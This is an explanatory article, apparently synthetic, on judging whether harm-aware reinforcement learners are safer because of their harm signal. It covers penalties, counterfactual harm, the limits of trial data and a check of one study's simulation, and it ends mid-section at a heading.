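# Comparing harm-aware learners with outcome-only and random baselines: what the comparison shows about the cause of safer behaviour

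## The four policies and what each comparison controls for

A harm-aware learner is a computer program that learns to make decisions and has information about harm separate from the outcome it tries to increase. Researchers build such learners for medical treatment, robots, text games and language-model assistants. To show that one works, they usually compare it with a learner that ignores harm, people's past decisions, and a policy that acts at random. If the harm-aware learner does the least harm of the four, researchers usually conclude that harm awareness made it safer.

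That conclusion contains two claims: that the learner does less harm, and that it does so *because of* the information about harm. The first can be established by measurement, but the second needs a comparison in which nothing else changed, and only one of the three comparisons comes close to that.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of these learners use reinforcement learning, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats as a framework for making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, with consequences that may be delayed. At each step, the learner observes a state, such as a patient's blood counts and symptoms, and takes an action, such as prescribing a drug. It then receives an outcome, a number that is higher when things go better. Most of the literature calls this number the reward. The state then changes, partly because of the action. A policy is a rule that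 specifies, for each state, either one action to take or a probability for each action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total outcome.

That total usually counts later outcomes for less. The learner multiplies the outcome at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

Y₀ + γY₁ + γ²Y₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, three monthly outcomes of 10 add up to 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. When γ is near zero, almost only the next outcome counts. Researchers often discount harm in the same way, so later harm counts less in training than immediate harm.

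Training maximises the expected outcome across everyone, so the best-scoring policy can still leave some individuals worse off. A harm signal is meant to account for those individual losses, which the total does not show separately.

### Penalties and constraints

A harm signal is any information about harm that reaches the learner separately from the outcome: a cost, a penalty or a label. There are two usual ways to put it to use. With a penalty, the learner maximises

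outcome − β × harm,

where β, the penalty weight, sets how much outcome the learner gives up to avoid one unit of harm. With a constraint, the learner maximises the outcome among those policies whose total harm stays at or below a chosen limit.

OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under a penalty, the designer sets the fine before training, and reckless driving may still be profitable if trips pay well enough. Under a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), gives two reasons for preferring the constraint. First, nobody can work out before training which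 penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a weight gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight may leave the learner unable to learn anything. Second, a weight that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not guarantee safety during training.

The two methods are closely related. A common way to enforce a limit is to raise the penalty weight while harm is above the limit and lower it while harm is below, which makes the constrained learner a penalised learner with a changing weight. The two can still reach different solutions, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show with a small example in *Position*. Let x be an angle between 0° and 90°, let the loss in performance be cos x, and let the quantity to limit be sin x. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted choice is 30°. If we instead replace the limit with a penalty and minimise cos x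 + c sin x, no fixed weight c gives 30°. The answer is 90° for every c below 1, which exceeds the limit, and 0° for every c above 1, which is well within the limit but has the worst possible performance.

An experiment that reports a single value of β tests only one of the family of policies called "the harm-aware learner". These policies range from one that hardly differs from an outcome-only learner to one that does little except avoid harm, and a small change in β can switch the learner from one extreme to the other. Setting β to zero, or removing the limit, turns the same program into an outcome-only learner, which shows what the learner that ignores harm is missing.

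### Counterfactual harm and the reference action

So far "harm" could be anything countable. In robot tasks it is usually collisions or steps spent in a forbidden zone. In medicine the word has a more demanding meaning, because it depends on how the patient would have done under another treatment. If a patient would score 3 on some scale of health after surgery and 5 after medication, surgery harms the patient by 2 points. If surgery led to a score of 6 instead, it would do no harm, even if the patient was still quite ill.

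A person suffers counterfactual harm when the action taken leaves them worse off than they would have been under the reference action, which here is medication. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly defines the harm of a decision by how much better things would have gone under a baseline decision. The choice of reference action determines what the decision-maker is blamed for. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, suggest a placebo when the question is whether a drug harms, and standard clinical practice when the question is whether a doctor was negligent. Whichever reference action is chosen, by definition it never does harm, so a learner that takes it more often will tend to have a lower harm rate (the share of individuals who suffer counterfactual harm), whether or not it can tell who was at risk.

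Richens and colleagues also give an example of how an outcome-only learner can miss harm entirely. Half of patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its harm rate is 10%, while the first treatment's is zero. A learner that maximises survival scores the two treatments equally. A learner that subtracts β times the harm rate scores the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.8 − 0.1β, so it chooses the first for any β above zero.

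There the harm-aware choice does not lower the total outcome, but more often it does. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026), whose experiments use exactly the four policies described below, gives an example with four patients who each face surgery or medication at two successive visits, with medication as the reference action. Surgery for everyone at both visits gives a total outcome of 30 and does harm in four of the eight decisions. Surgery at the first visit and medication at the second gives 29 and does harm in two. With a penalty of β for each harmful decision, the scores are 30 − 4β and 29 − 2β, so the second plan scores higher when β exceeds one half. A limit of one harmful decision in four would rule out surgery at both visits, whatever its outcome.

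### What changes between one policy and another

The harm-aware learner is one of the four policies. The outcome-only learner is the same learner without the harm signal. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the recorded data, for example the past decisions of doctors. The random policy picks every available action with equal probability, whatever the state. They differ in more than their treatment of harm:

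| Policy | Learns | Aims at the outcome | Takes harm into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-aware learner | yes | yes | yes, through the harm signal |
| Outcome-only learner | yes | yes | no |
| Behaviour policy | not during the experiment | as far as the people behind it did | often, in ways nobody recorded |
| Random policy | no | no | no |

Only the last column differs between the top two rows. This makes the comparison an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well AI systems plan such experiments, counts changing a part as well as removing it. A researcher could, for instance, keep the penalty and feed it random numbers. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) make several such changes in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks. They train three versions of one standard algorithm, one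 that ignores cost, one that subtracts cost from the reward, and one that adjusts the penalty weight to meet a limit.

Ray and colleagues point out that the outcome-only learner also shows whether performance and safety conflict in the task. If a learner that ignores harm performs well without causing any, there is nothing for a harm signal to improve.

All this holds only if everything else is equal, and it often is not. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running such experiments, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn that researchers spend months tuning their own algorithm and far less time on its rivals. A harm-aware learner also has an extra setting to tune, β, which gives it more chances to perform well. They say researchers should, at a minimum, try the same number of settings for each algorithm. For example, if the harm-aware learner is tested with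 three learning rates and two values of β for each, the outcome-only learner should be tested with six learning rates. Where harm comes from choosing the wrong treatment, a badly tuned outcome-only learner chooses wrongly more often, which makes the advantage of harm awareness look larger than it is. But where the danger lies on the route to a goal, an outcome-only learner that never learned to reach the goal may meet few hazards, which makes the advantage look too small.

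Patterson and colleagues recommend testing a new component by adding it to two existing algorithms and comparing each modified algorithm with its own original. Comparing the improved version of one algorithm with the plain version of the other would mix the effect of the component with every other difference between the algorithms. Comparing a harm-aware version of one algorithm with an outcome-only version of another has the same problem, even though the labels on the graph make it look like the right comparison.

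For a hospital deciding whether to adopt a learned policy, the relevant comparison is with the behaviour policy, which represents doctors' past practice, because the hospital wants to know whether patients would fare better than they do now. This comparison is weak evidence about what causes safer behaviour, because the learner and the doctors differ in their aims, in what they know about the patient and in how consistently they act. Doctors also try to avoid harm, so the comparison does not set a policy that considers harm against one that ignores it. The evidence is even weaker in a simulation, where the researcher writes the behaviour policy and can make it as careless as they like.

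The random policy gives a sense of scale. Patterson and colleagues recount how a reviewer of an early paper on the card game hearts asked for a random player, since without one there was no way to tell whether the reported scores were good. A learner that cannot beat random choice on outcomes has learned nothing useful, but a policy can beat it on harm without learning anything. Always taking the reference action does no counterfactual harm, so it beats random choice on harm whenever random choice harms anyone. The comparison therefore needs to include both harm and outcome. How harmful random choice is also depends on the task. It gives the reference treatment half the time when there are two treatments, but only a quarter of the time when there are four. Random actions can also be enough for some basic behaviour. OpenAI notes that a four-legged robot in Safety Gym stays upright and moves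 about under a uniformly random policy.

A line of arithmetic shows why a large gap to the random policy is poor evidence that the harm signal was responsible. Write H for the harm rate of each policy. Then

H(random) − H(harm-aware) = [H(random) − H(outcome-only)] + [H(outcome-only) − H(harm-aware)].

The first bracket, the random policy's harm rate minus the outcome-only learner's, measures the effect of learning to pursue the outcome, which reduces harm in any task where better choices happen to be safer. The second bracket, the outcome-only learner's rate minus the harm-aware learner's, measures the effect of the harm signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rates are 40% for random choice, 25% for the outcome-only learner and 20% for the harm-aware learner. The harm-aware learner's rate is 20 points below that of random choice, but ordinary learning accounts for 15 of those points.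 Even if the harm signal had no effect, or slightly increased harm, the harm-aware learner would still do much better than random choice. The same calculation works with the behaviour policy in place of the random one, but the first bracket then also includes every difference between the learner and the people who made the decisions.

Two otherwise identical learners can still differ by chance. A run is one complete training and test of a learner, and its seed is the number that fixes its chance events, such as the starting values of a neural network or the order in which situations arise. Runs of the same program with different seeds can produce policies that behave quite differently, so a harm-aware learner may beat an outcome-only learner once through luck. Researchers therefore repeat the runs and report a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that covers the true value in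 a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. There are several such methods, with different assumptions. The interval accounts only for luck. A very narrow interval around the gap between the harm-aware learner and the random policy makes it nearly certain that the gap is real, but doesn't show how the gap divides between the two brackets.

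## Theory: what it means for harm awareness to be the cause, and when harm can be measured

Suppose a researcher trains a learner many times with the harm signal and many times without it, and keeps the data, the algorithm and the tuning the same. The causal effect of the signal on harm is

effect = E[H with the signal] − E[H without it],

where H is the harm rate of the policy that a run produces and E is the average over runs, which evens out the luck of any single run. A negative effect means that the signal lowered harm.

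Keeping the tuning the same means searching equally thoroughly for each learner's settings and picking the best ones by the same rule. The settings themselves may differ, because a penalty changes the size of the numbers the learner trains on, and a learning rate that suits the harm-aware learner may not suit the outcome-only one. The need for a shared rule is easy to overlook. A researcher who picks the harm-aware learner's settings by how little harm they do is already using the harm signal, regardless of what happens in training.

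### Three claims about the cause

The effect is a total effect, and "harm awareness made the learner safer" can mean at least three things about where that effect comes from. Each meaning needs its own comparison to test it.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The harm term in the objective lowered harm | The same learner with β = 0 |
| The information in the harm signal lowered harm | The same learner with a signal that is unrelated to who is at risk |
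| The policy avoids harm case by case, and does not just act less | A policy that takes the reference action equally often, without regard to risk |

An invented example shows how some of the claims can be true when others are false. Patients come in two equally common types, and a doctor can either treat a patient or do nothing, which is the reference action. In type G, treatment raises the outcome by 2 on average and harms 10% of patients. In type B, it raises the outcome by 0.5 on average and harms 40%.

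An outcome-only learner treats everyone, because treatment raises the average outcome for both types. The average gain is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, and the harm rate is (10% + 40%)/2 = 25%. A harm-aware learner with β = 5 scores treatment at 2 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 for type G and 0.5 − 5 × 0.4 = −1.5 for type B. It therefore treats only type G, and its average gain is 1.0 with a harm rate of 5%.

The harm term lowered the harm rate by 20 points. But the harm-aware learner also treats half as many people, which lowers harm by itself. A caution-matched policy separates the two effects. It takes the reference action as often as the harm-aware learner does but chooses the patients at random, so here it treats a random half of them.

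| Policy | Treats | Average gain | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | everyone | 1.25 | 25% |
| Caution-matched | a random half | 0.625 | 12.5% |
| Harm-aware, β = 5 | type G | 1.0 | 5% |
| Always reference | nobody | 0 | 0% |

Treating fewer people accounts for 12.5 points of the 20-point drop (25% to 12.5%), and better selection of whom to treat accounts for the other 7.5 (12.5% to 5%). A harm-aware learner that had only learned to treat fewer people would match the caution-matched policy on both gain and harm.

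Such a control has a precedent in the evaluation of treatment rules. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (Imai and Li, 2019) compares a rule with one that treats the same proportion of people at random. In their example, a rule that treats 80% of people has a better average outcome than one that treats 20%, but a worse one than treating a random 80%. The 80% rule looks good only because treatment helps on average and the rule treats many people. Imai and Li measure outcomes, and their main motive is that treatment costs money, but the argument also applies to harm in reverse, since a policy can look safe only because it treats few people.

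If β is large enough, the harm-aware learner becomes the always-reference policy, which helps nobody. Treating type B is worthwhile only while 0.5 exceeds 0.4β (β below 1.25), and treating type G only while 2 exceeds 0.1β (β below 20). The harm-aware learner therefore behaves exactly like the outcome-only learner when β is below 1.25, and treats nobody when β is above 20. An experimenter who tried only β = 1 would find no effect of harm awareness, and one who tried only β = 25 would find no harm at all.

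Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, consider one decision between two options with a good or bad result. They prove that the best policy under a limit on the harm rate treats the groups in which the average gain exceeds β times the harm rate, with a larger β for a stricter limit. They warn that a badly chosen limit leads to a trivial policy, which either treats nobody or ignores harm, and they suggest working out which limits correspond to a range of values of β before choosing a limit.

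### Selective without the signal

The caution-matched policy ignores the patient's type, including how type relates to the outcome. The 7.5 points therefore measure how well the harm-aware learner picks its patients, but do not show that it learned to do so from the harm signal.

Suppose a researcher replaces the signal with its average, so that the penalty for treating any patient is 5 × 25% = 1.25. Type G now scores 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 and type B scores 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75. The learner no longer has information about who is at risk, but it still treats only type G, with the same gain and harm rate as before. The harm term therefore lowered harm, but the information in the signal contributed nothing. The patients who gain least are also the ones in most danger, so a learner that treats only when the gain is larger will avoid them anyway.

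The result changes when the type that gains more from treatment is also harmed more often. Suppose treatment raises the outcome by 1 and harms 40% of people in one type, and raises it by 0.5 and harms 10% in the other, with β = 3. With the true signal, the scores are 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the learner treats only the safer type and has a harm rate of 5%. With a flat charge of 3 × 25% = 0.75, the scores are 0.25 and −0.25, so it treats only the more dangerous type and has a harm rate of 20%. The outcome-only learner again treats everyone and harms 25%. Of the 20-point difference in harm rate between the outcome-only learner and the learner with the true signal, the flat charge accounts for 5 points and the information about each type's risk accounts for 15.

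If learning from outcomes alone already teaches a learner to avoid danger in a task, that task cannot test whether the information in a harm signal matters, however much harm drops. Replacing the signal with random noise of the same average tests the same thing as replacing it with a constant penalty.

### Why a trial cannot reveal the harm rate

The example took the harm rates as given. This is reasonable for harm that an observer can count directly, such as collisions or episodes of serious bleeding, because the researcher can run the policy and take the average. But counterfactual harm compares two outcomes for the same person, and nobody observes both.

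A randomised trial does not solve the problem. Let the outcome be good or bad, let p₁ be the share of people who do well with treatment, and let p₀ be the share who do well under the reference action. A large enough trial gives both numbers exactly. But the population contains four kinds of people: those who do well either way (share a), those whom treatment helps (b), those whom it harms (h) and those who do badly either way (n). The trial supplies only two facts about them:

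a + b = p₁ and a + h = p₀.

Subtracting one from the other gives b − h = p₁ − p₀, so the average effect is the share helped minus the share harmed. Adding the same number to both b and h leaves the average effect unchanged.

The two facts do limit h, however. Since h = p₀ − a, the share harmed is smallest when a is as large as possible. As a can exceed neither p₀ nor p₁, h is at least p₀ − p₁, and at least zero. In the other direction, h cannot exceed p₀, because treatment can harm only people who would have done well without it. Nor can it exceed 1 − p₁, because everyone whom treatment harms does badly with it. So

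max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.5, the share harmed lies anywhere between 0 and 40%. The two extremes look like this:

| | Well either way | Helped | Harmed | Badly either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Most harm | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |

Both populations would give the same trial results, however many patients took part, even though treatment never hurts anyone in one population and leaves two people in five worse off in the other.

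A drug trial described by Wu and colleagues shows how wide the range can be in practice. In 2001, the PROWESS trial gave 1,690 patients with severe sepsis either the drug Xigris or a placebo. Mortality after 28 days was 31% in the control group and about 6 points lower with the drug. Given those figures, the share of patients who died with the drug but would have lived without it could be anywhere between 0 and 25%. Researchers could measure a side effect directly from the trial, and a separate analysis linked the drug to a rise of 1.5% in serious bleeding. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2011.

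Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning that no method can narrow them without more data or further assumptions. He also identifies the rare cases in which the share harmed can be worked out from data. For two policies, these are the cases where, in practically every group of people with the same recorded characteristics, either the policies choose the same treatment or the outcome under one of the treatments never varies.

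Recorded characteristics do help, because the bounds apply within each group and can then be averaged. For example, with the same p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.5, the population might consist of two equal groups. In one, 90% do well without treatment and 95% with it, and in the other, 10% do well without it and 25% with it. The upper limits on harm are min(0.9, 0.05) = 5% and min(0.1, 0.75) = 10%, so at most 7.5% of the whole population is harmed, rather than at most 40%. The range narrows further when the characteristics predict the outcome better.

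Kallus shows that when an outcome is simply good or bad, the lower bound on harm is always zero for the policy that gives each group the treatment with the better average outcome. The data are therefore always consistent with that policy harming nobody. An outcome-only learner aims for this policy, so no amount of trial data can prove that an ideal outcome-only learner harms anyone, or that a harm-aware learner harms fewer people. Such proof is sometimes possible with a numerical outcome, for example when the outcome under one action never varies. If everyone scores 1 under the reference action, while half score 0 and half score 3 with treatment, then treatment harms half the patients even though it raises the average.

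Adding non-experimental data to experimental data can also help, sometimes making exact harm rates computable. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) discusses a much-debated numerical example by Mueller and Pearl in which this happens. The treatment lowers the death rate by 28 points in both women and men, but it saves 28% of women and harms none, while it saves 49% of men and harms 21%. Scauda and colleagues add that exact harm rates can rarely be computed this way in reality.

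### Filling the gap with an assumption

A learner that penalises counterfactual harm needs a harm rate, but the data give only a range. The cautious choice is the top of that range. Scauda and colleagues use it to rank groups by average gain divided by worst-case harm, then change treatment for the highest-ranked groups first until the total reaches a set limit. In one of their examples, switching a first group to its best treatment raises the share who do well from 15% to 65%, and switching a second group raises it from 55% to 95%. The average gain is larger in the first group, at 50 points against 40. But the worst-case harm is min(0.15, 0.35) = 15% in the first group and min(0.55, 0.05) = 5% in the second, so the ratios are 3.3 and 8, and the second group is switched first.

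The true share harmed may be far below the maximum, which occurs only if the patients who do badly with treatment are, as far as possible, those who would have done well without it. Usually we expect a positive correlation between the two outcomes, because a robust patient tends to do well either way. Wu and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the share harmed is at most p₀ × (1 − p₁), the value it would have if the outcomes were unrelated. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.6, this is 20%, half the earlier maximum.

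Li and colleagues go further and assume the whole relation between the two outcomes. They use a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. With a Gaussian copula and normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate of action a relative to the reference action a′ in state x is

Φ( (r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / σ ), with σ² = σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′.

Here r is the average outcome of an action in that state, σₐ and σₐ′ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, ρ is the correlation between them, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The difference between a person's two outcomes is normally distributed, with the average gain as its mean and σ as its standard deviation, and the harm rate is the probability that this difference is negative.

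Data can supply everything in the formula except ρ, which describes how two outcomes of one person go together. Let the average gain be 1 and both standard deviations 2. Then the harm rate depends on the assumed correlation as follows:

| Assumed ρ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 40% | 36% | 31% | 13% | 0% |

The assumed value of ρ can change what the learner does. With β = 3, treatment scores 1 − 3 × 0.36 = −0.08 if ρ is 0, so the learner withholds it. If ρ is 0.5, treatment scores 1 − 3 × 0.31 = 0.07, so the learner gives it. Li and colleagues recommend varying ρ over a plausible range to see whether the conclusions hold.

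The learner computes this kind of harm signal from the same outcomes that the outcome-only learner sees, plus an assumed value of ρ, so the signal contains no new observation of harm. It does add the spread of the outcomes, which an average leaves out. But if the spread and ρ are the same in every state, the harm rate depends only on the average gain, falling as the gain rises, and the signal adds nothing that could distinguish one patient from another. With standard deviations of 2, ρ = 0.5 and β = 3, penalising harm in a single decision amounts to treating whenever the average gain exceeds about 0.95, and an outcome-only learner with that threshold would make the same choices. Scauda and colleagues find something similar for their ranking. When outcomes are jointly normal and there is one common lower limit on the correlation, their ranking is the same as ranking by average gain divided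 by standard deviation, whatever the limit.

### Can an objective based only on outcomes avoid harm?

Counterfactual harm is hard to measure, but penalising something visible instead, such as bad outcomes or large fluctuations, can go wrong. Richens and colleagues give an example in which Alice has invested $80 and her return is normally distributed, with the mean and standard deviation both $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The reference action is to leave the investment alone.

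An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the free $10, however heavy the penalty. The $10 doesn't reduce the market's swings, and the assistant is penalised for those swings as if it had caused them, so it prefers to resize or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm chooses the $10 or, if its penalty weight is low, multiplies the investment by 20, and it never lowers Alice's expected return.

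Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it is the expected value of some score computed from the situation, the action and the outcome. This covers ordinary rewards, costs and human feedback on results. They call an action *strictly harmful* if another available action has at least as high an expected utility for the user and a lower expected harm. They prove that, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a policy that maximises the objective take strictly harmful actions, even if it is retrained under the new conditions. By contrast, a policy that maximises utility minus β times counterfactual harm never takes a strictly harmful action, for any β above zero.

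The theorem assumes a single decision, with no hidden factor influencing both the action and the outcome. It also assumes that at least two actions are available besides the reference action. Finally, the user must care enough about the outcome that, for any two of these actions, the best result of either beats the worst result of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would violate this condition.

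The proof's reasoning is close to the argument about trials. In that argument, two treatments each have an 80% survival rate for a disease that kills half of untreated patients, but the first harms nobody and the second harms 10%. In a second hypothetical world, the harm rates are swapped, while survival with and without treatment is unchanged. A designer could discourage the second treatment by counting deaths after it as worse than deaths after the first. This leads to the right choice in the original world, but in the second world the learner still prefers the first treatment, which is now the harmful one. A factual objective depends only on how often each outcome follows each action. Those frequencies are identical in the two worlds, so the objective must rank the treatments the same way in both.

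A score that rewards only the reference action is an exception to the theorem, because it is factual but a learner that maximises it never does counterfactual harm. The proof compares actions other than the reference with one another, so the theorem is best read as applying to learners that have to choose among treatments.

The result shows that a bad change in conditions exists, but not that such changes are common or that an outcome-only learner does more harm in any particular experiment. The objective that penalises counterfactual harm succeeds in both worlds only because it uses a causal model, which supplies the true harm rate in each. A learner that had to estimate harm from survival rates would get the same data in both worlds and make the same choice. If it assumed the worst case, it would assign both treatments a harm rate of min(0.5, 0.2) = 20% and have no reason to prefer either.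 A harm-aware learner can do better only if its signal contains information that outcome frequencies do not, such as how the treatment kills.

### The objection about the default action

Harm rates depend on the reference action, which Richens and colleagues call the default action. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) offer a rival account whose main target is this default action. They replace it with a default utility, a level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have led to a better one. They accept that people will disagree about the level, and regard this as an advantage because it shows where the disagreement lies. In one of their cases, a patient dies because an automated system missed an operable tumour that a human would probably have found.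 The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would have achieved. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy overall, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) raise three objections to the earlier definition in a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm*. The definition counts an action as a cause only if the result would have been different without it. It compares each treatment separately with no treatment, rather than comparing all the options together, and it takes the result of no treatment as the default. By their analysis, the two treatments with an 80% survival rate harm 16% and 20% of patients, rather than 0% and 10%. The first treatment harms 16% because a fifth of patients die after it, and the second would have cured four in five of them. The second treatment harms everyone it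 kills, which is 20% of patients, including those the disease would have killed anyway.

Richens and colleagues reply that every claim about harm, like every claim about how well a drug works, involves a comparison, and that it is better to choose the comparison openly. Calling an action the default means only that it is no worse than itself, not that it is morally right or harmless in every sense. They also argue that the rival definition finds harm where someone merely failed to help. The first treatment, for example, leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would, and medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo, not against the best option for each patient. They add that the rival definition takes too much computation to use on any but simple models.

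The theorem holds for whatever default action the designer picks, so the objection does not refute it. But the objection matters a great deal for measuring how much safer a learner is. The first treatment is less harmful on both accounts, but a learner that switches a patient population from the second treatment to the first lowers harm by 10 points on one account and by 4 on the other.

Changing the default action can even reverse the ranking of the learners. In the example with types G and B, suppose that treatment is the default, as it might be where treatment is standard care, and that the 60% of type B whom treatment does not harm all benefit from it. The outcome-only learner treats everyone, so by definition it harms nobody. The harm-aware learner with β = 5, trained with doing nothing as the default, withholds treatment from type B. This leaves 60% of type B, or 30% of all patients,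 worse off than if they had been treated.

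## Simulations in which both outcomes are known

A trial shows each patient's outcome under only one action. In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations that produce the outcomes, so they can work out how the same simulated patient, with the same luck, would have done under the reference action, and can count harm directly. Li and colleagues use such a simulation to compare all four policies. The harm-aware learner is clearly the safest, but their equations are simple enough to check by hand, and checking them raises doubts about what makes it safer.

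### Estimate the harm, subtract it, then learn

The method works from recorded data and has two stages. The first stage estimates the average outcome of each action in each state, and the spread of outcomes around that average. It puts these estimates and an assumed correlation ρ into the copula formula for the harm rate, and then replaces every recorded outcome with a score:

score = outcome − β × estimated harm rate of the action taken.

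The second stage is fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm for learning a policy from recorded data. Q(x, a) stands for the total discounted score that a patient can expect after action a in state x, if every later action is the best available. The algorithm starts with Q at zero everywhere. In each round, it calculates a target for every recorded step,

target = score + γ × (highest current Q in the next state),

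and fits a new Q to these targets. After one round Q covers only the immediate score, after two rounds it covers two steps, and each further round looks one step further ahead. The final policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state. Li and colleagues use a small neural network for Q and set γ to 0.9.

They also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is the sum of three errors: one from estimating the harm rate, one from fitting Q to finite data, and one that shrinks by a factor of γ with each round. The proof assumes that Q is a weighted sum of fixed features, so it does not strictly cover the neural network in the experiments.

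The outcome-only learner skips the first stage and runs the second on the recorded outcomes. Both learners use the same data, network and training procedure, so the comparison is a proper ablation of the harm term.

### The two tasks and their results

In both tasks, a single number X describes the patient's state, and the action A is either 0, the reference action, or 1. The linear task follows these equations:

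next X = 0.8X − 0.2 + 0.3A + noise

outcome = 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.6AX + noise

The nonlinear task follows these:

next X = tanh(0.7X + 0.5A − 0.25) + 0.25 sin(1.3X + 0.5A) + noise

outcome = 0.3 + 0.25 sin(X + 0.4A) + 0.15(X + 0.3A)² + 0.2A cos(1.5X) − 0.3A + noise

Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients for 20 steps and repeated the simulation 100 times. The table gives the averages. Harm is the average size of the loss relative to the reference action, not the share of patients harmed.

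| Policy | Linear: outcome | Linear: harm | Nonlinear: outcome | Nonlinear: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 2.304 | 0.126 | 3.780 | 0.096 |
| Harm-aware | 2.264 | 0.070 | 3.393 | 0.036 |
| Behaviour | 1.249 | 0.133 | 2.783 | 0.099 |
| Random | 1.548 | 0.134 | 2.799 | 0.079 |

In the linear task, the harm-aware learner causes 44% less harm than the outcome-only learner and gives up 2% of the outcome. In the nonlinear task, it causes 63% less harm and gives up 10%. The averages hardly change between 100 and 2,000 patients, so a shortage of data does not explain the gap.

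The outcome-only learner is needed to separate the effect of the harm term from the effect of learning to pursue the outcome. In the linear task, the harm-aware learner scores 0.064 lower on harm than random choice. Learning to pursue the outcome accounts for 0.008 of that reduction, and the harm term accounts for 0.056. In the nonlinear task, learning to pursue the outcome raises harm by 0.017 compared with random choice, and the harm term then lowers it by 0.060. Comparing the harm-aware learner only with random choice in the nonlinear task would show a reduction of 0.043, which understates the effect of the harm term.

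Scoring is easier here than in the paper's application to HIV treatment, because the simulator supplies both outcomes and the scoring doesn't have to assume how they are related. The learner still needs that assumption. Li and colleagues set ρ = 1 in training, which is the true value here because the simulator's equations add the same noise to a patient's outcome whichever action the patient receives. The results therefore show how the method performs when its one untestable assumption is correct.

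### A behaviour policy that is worse than chance

The behaviour policy takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5X)), which is 62% at X = 1 and 38% at X = −1. In the linear task, the immediate effect of action 1 is −0.6X, a loss of 0.6 at X = 1 and a gain of 0.6 at X = −1. The simulated doctors therefore tend to give the treatment when it does immediate harm and withhold it when it would help. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability would give a better expected immediate outcome in every state except X = 0.

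This explains why the behaviour policy scores lower on the outcome than random choice (1.249 against 1.548). Its low score comes from the equation that Li and colleagues chose, so beating this policy is no evidence that a harm-aware learner would do better than real doctors. A more informative simulation would include a competent behaviour policy, for example one that usually picks the action with the better immediate outcome but sometimes makes mistakes.

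### Immediate losses and later gains

Since both outcomes contain the same noise, action 1 in the linear task harms every patient with X above 0 and no patient with X below 0. The true harm rate is therefore always 0 or 1. The harm penalty is the full β whenever action 1 lowers the average immediate outcome, even slightly, and zero otherwise. It adds no information about individual patients beyond what the average outcomes show.

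Action 1 also raises the next X by 0.3, which in the linear task can increase later discounted outcomes by as much as 0.39. A learner that looks ahead may therefore accept an immediate loss to improve later outcomes, but the harm score includes only the loss.

The nonlinear task gives a starker example. Without the noise, a patient who always receives action 1 settles near X = 0.98 and has an outcome of 0.51 at each step, while one who always receives the reference action settles near X = −0.97 and has an outcome of 0.23. But at X = 0.98, switching to the reference action for one step would give the first patient 0.65. By the paper's definition, action 1 therefore harms this patient by 0.14 at every step, although the patient is more than twice as well off as the second.

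So the harm-aware learner may be more careful with patients, or only more short-sighted. An outcome-only learner with γ = 0 would help show which. It considers only the immediate outcome, so if it estimated the averages correctly, it would take action 1 only where action 1 does no harm by this definition. It would therefore do no counterfactual harm, even though it receives no harm signal.

In the linear task, this short-sighted learner would follow a simple rule: take action 1 when X is below 0 and the reference action otherwise. The expected outcome is then 0.3 − 0.2X for negative X and 0.3 + 0.4X for positive X, so it is never below 0.3. Over 20 steps with γ = 0.9, the discounted total is at least 2.63. That is more than the 2.304 of the outcome-only learner, the best result in the table, and the rule harms nobody. Either both learners missed a very easy policy, or the program that produced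 the table differs from the published equations. (The published formula for the outcome also divides by the number of steps, but the tabulated values are far too large to be averages and look like totals.)

### What the harm score counts

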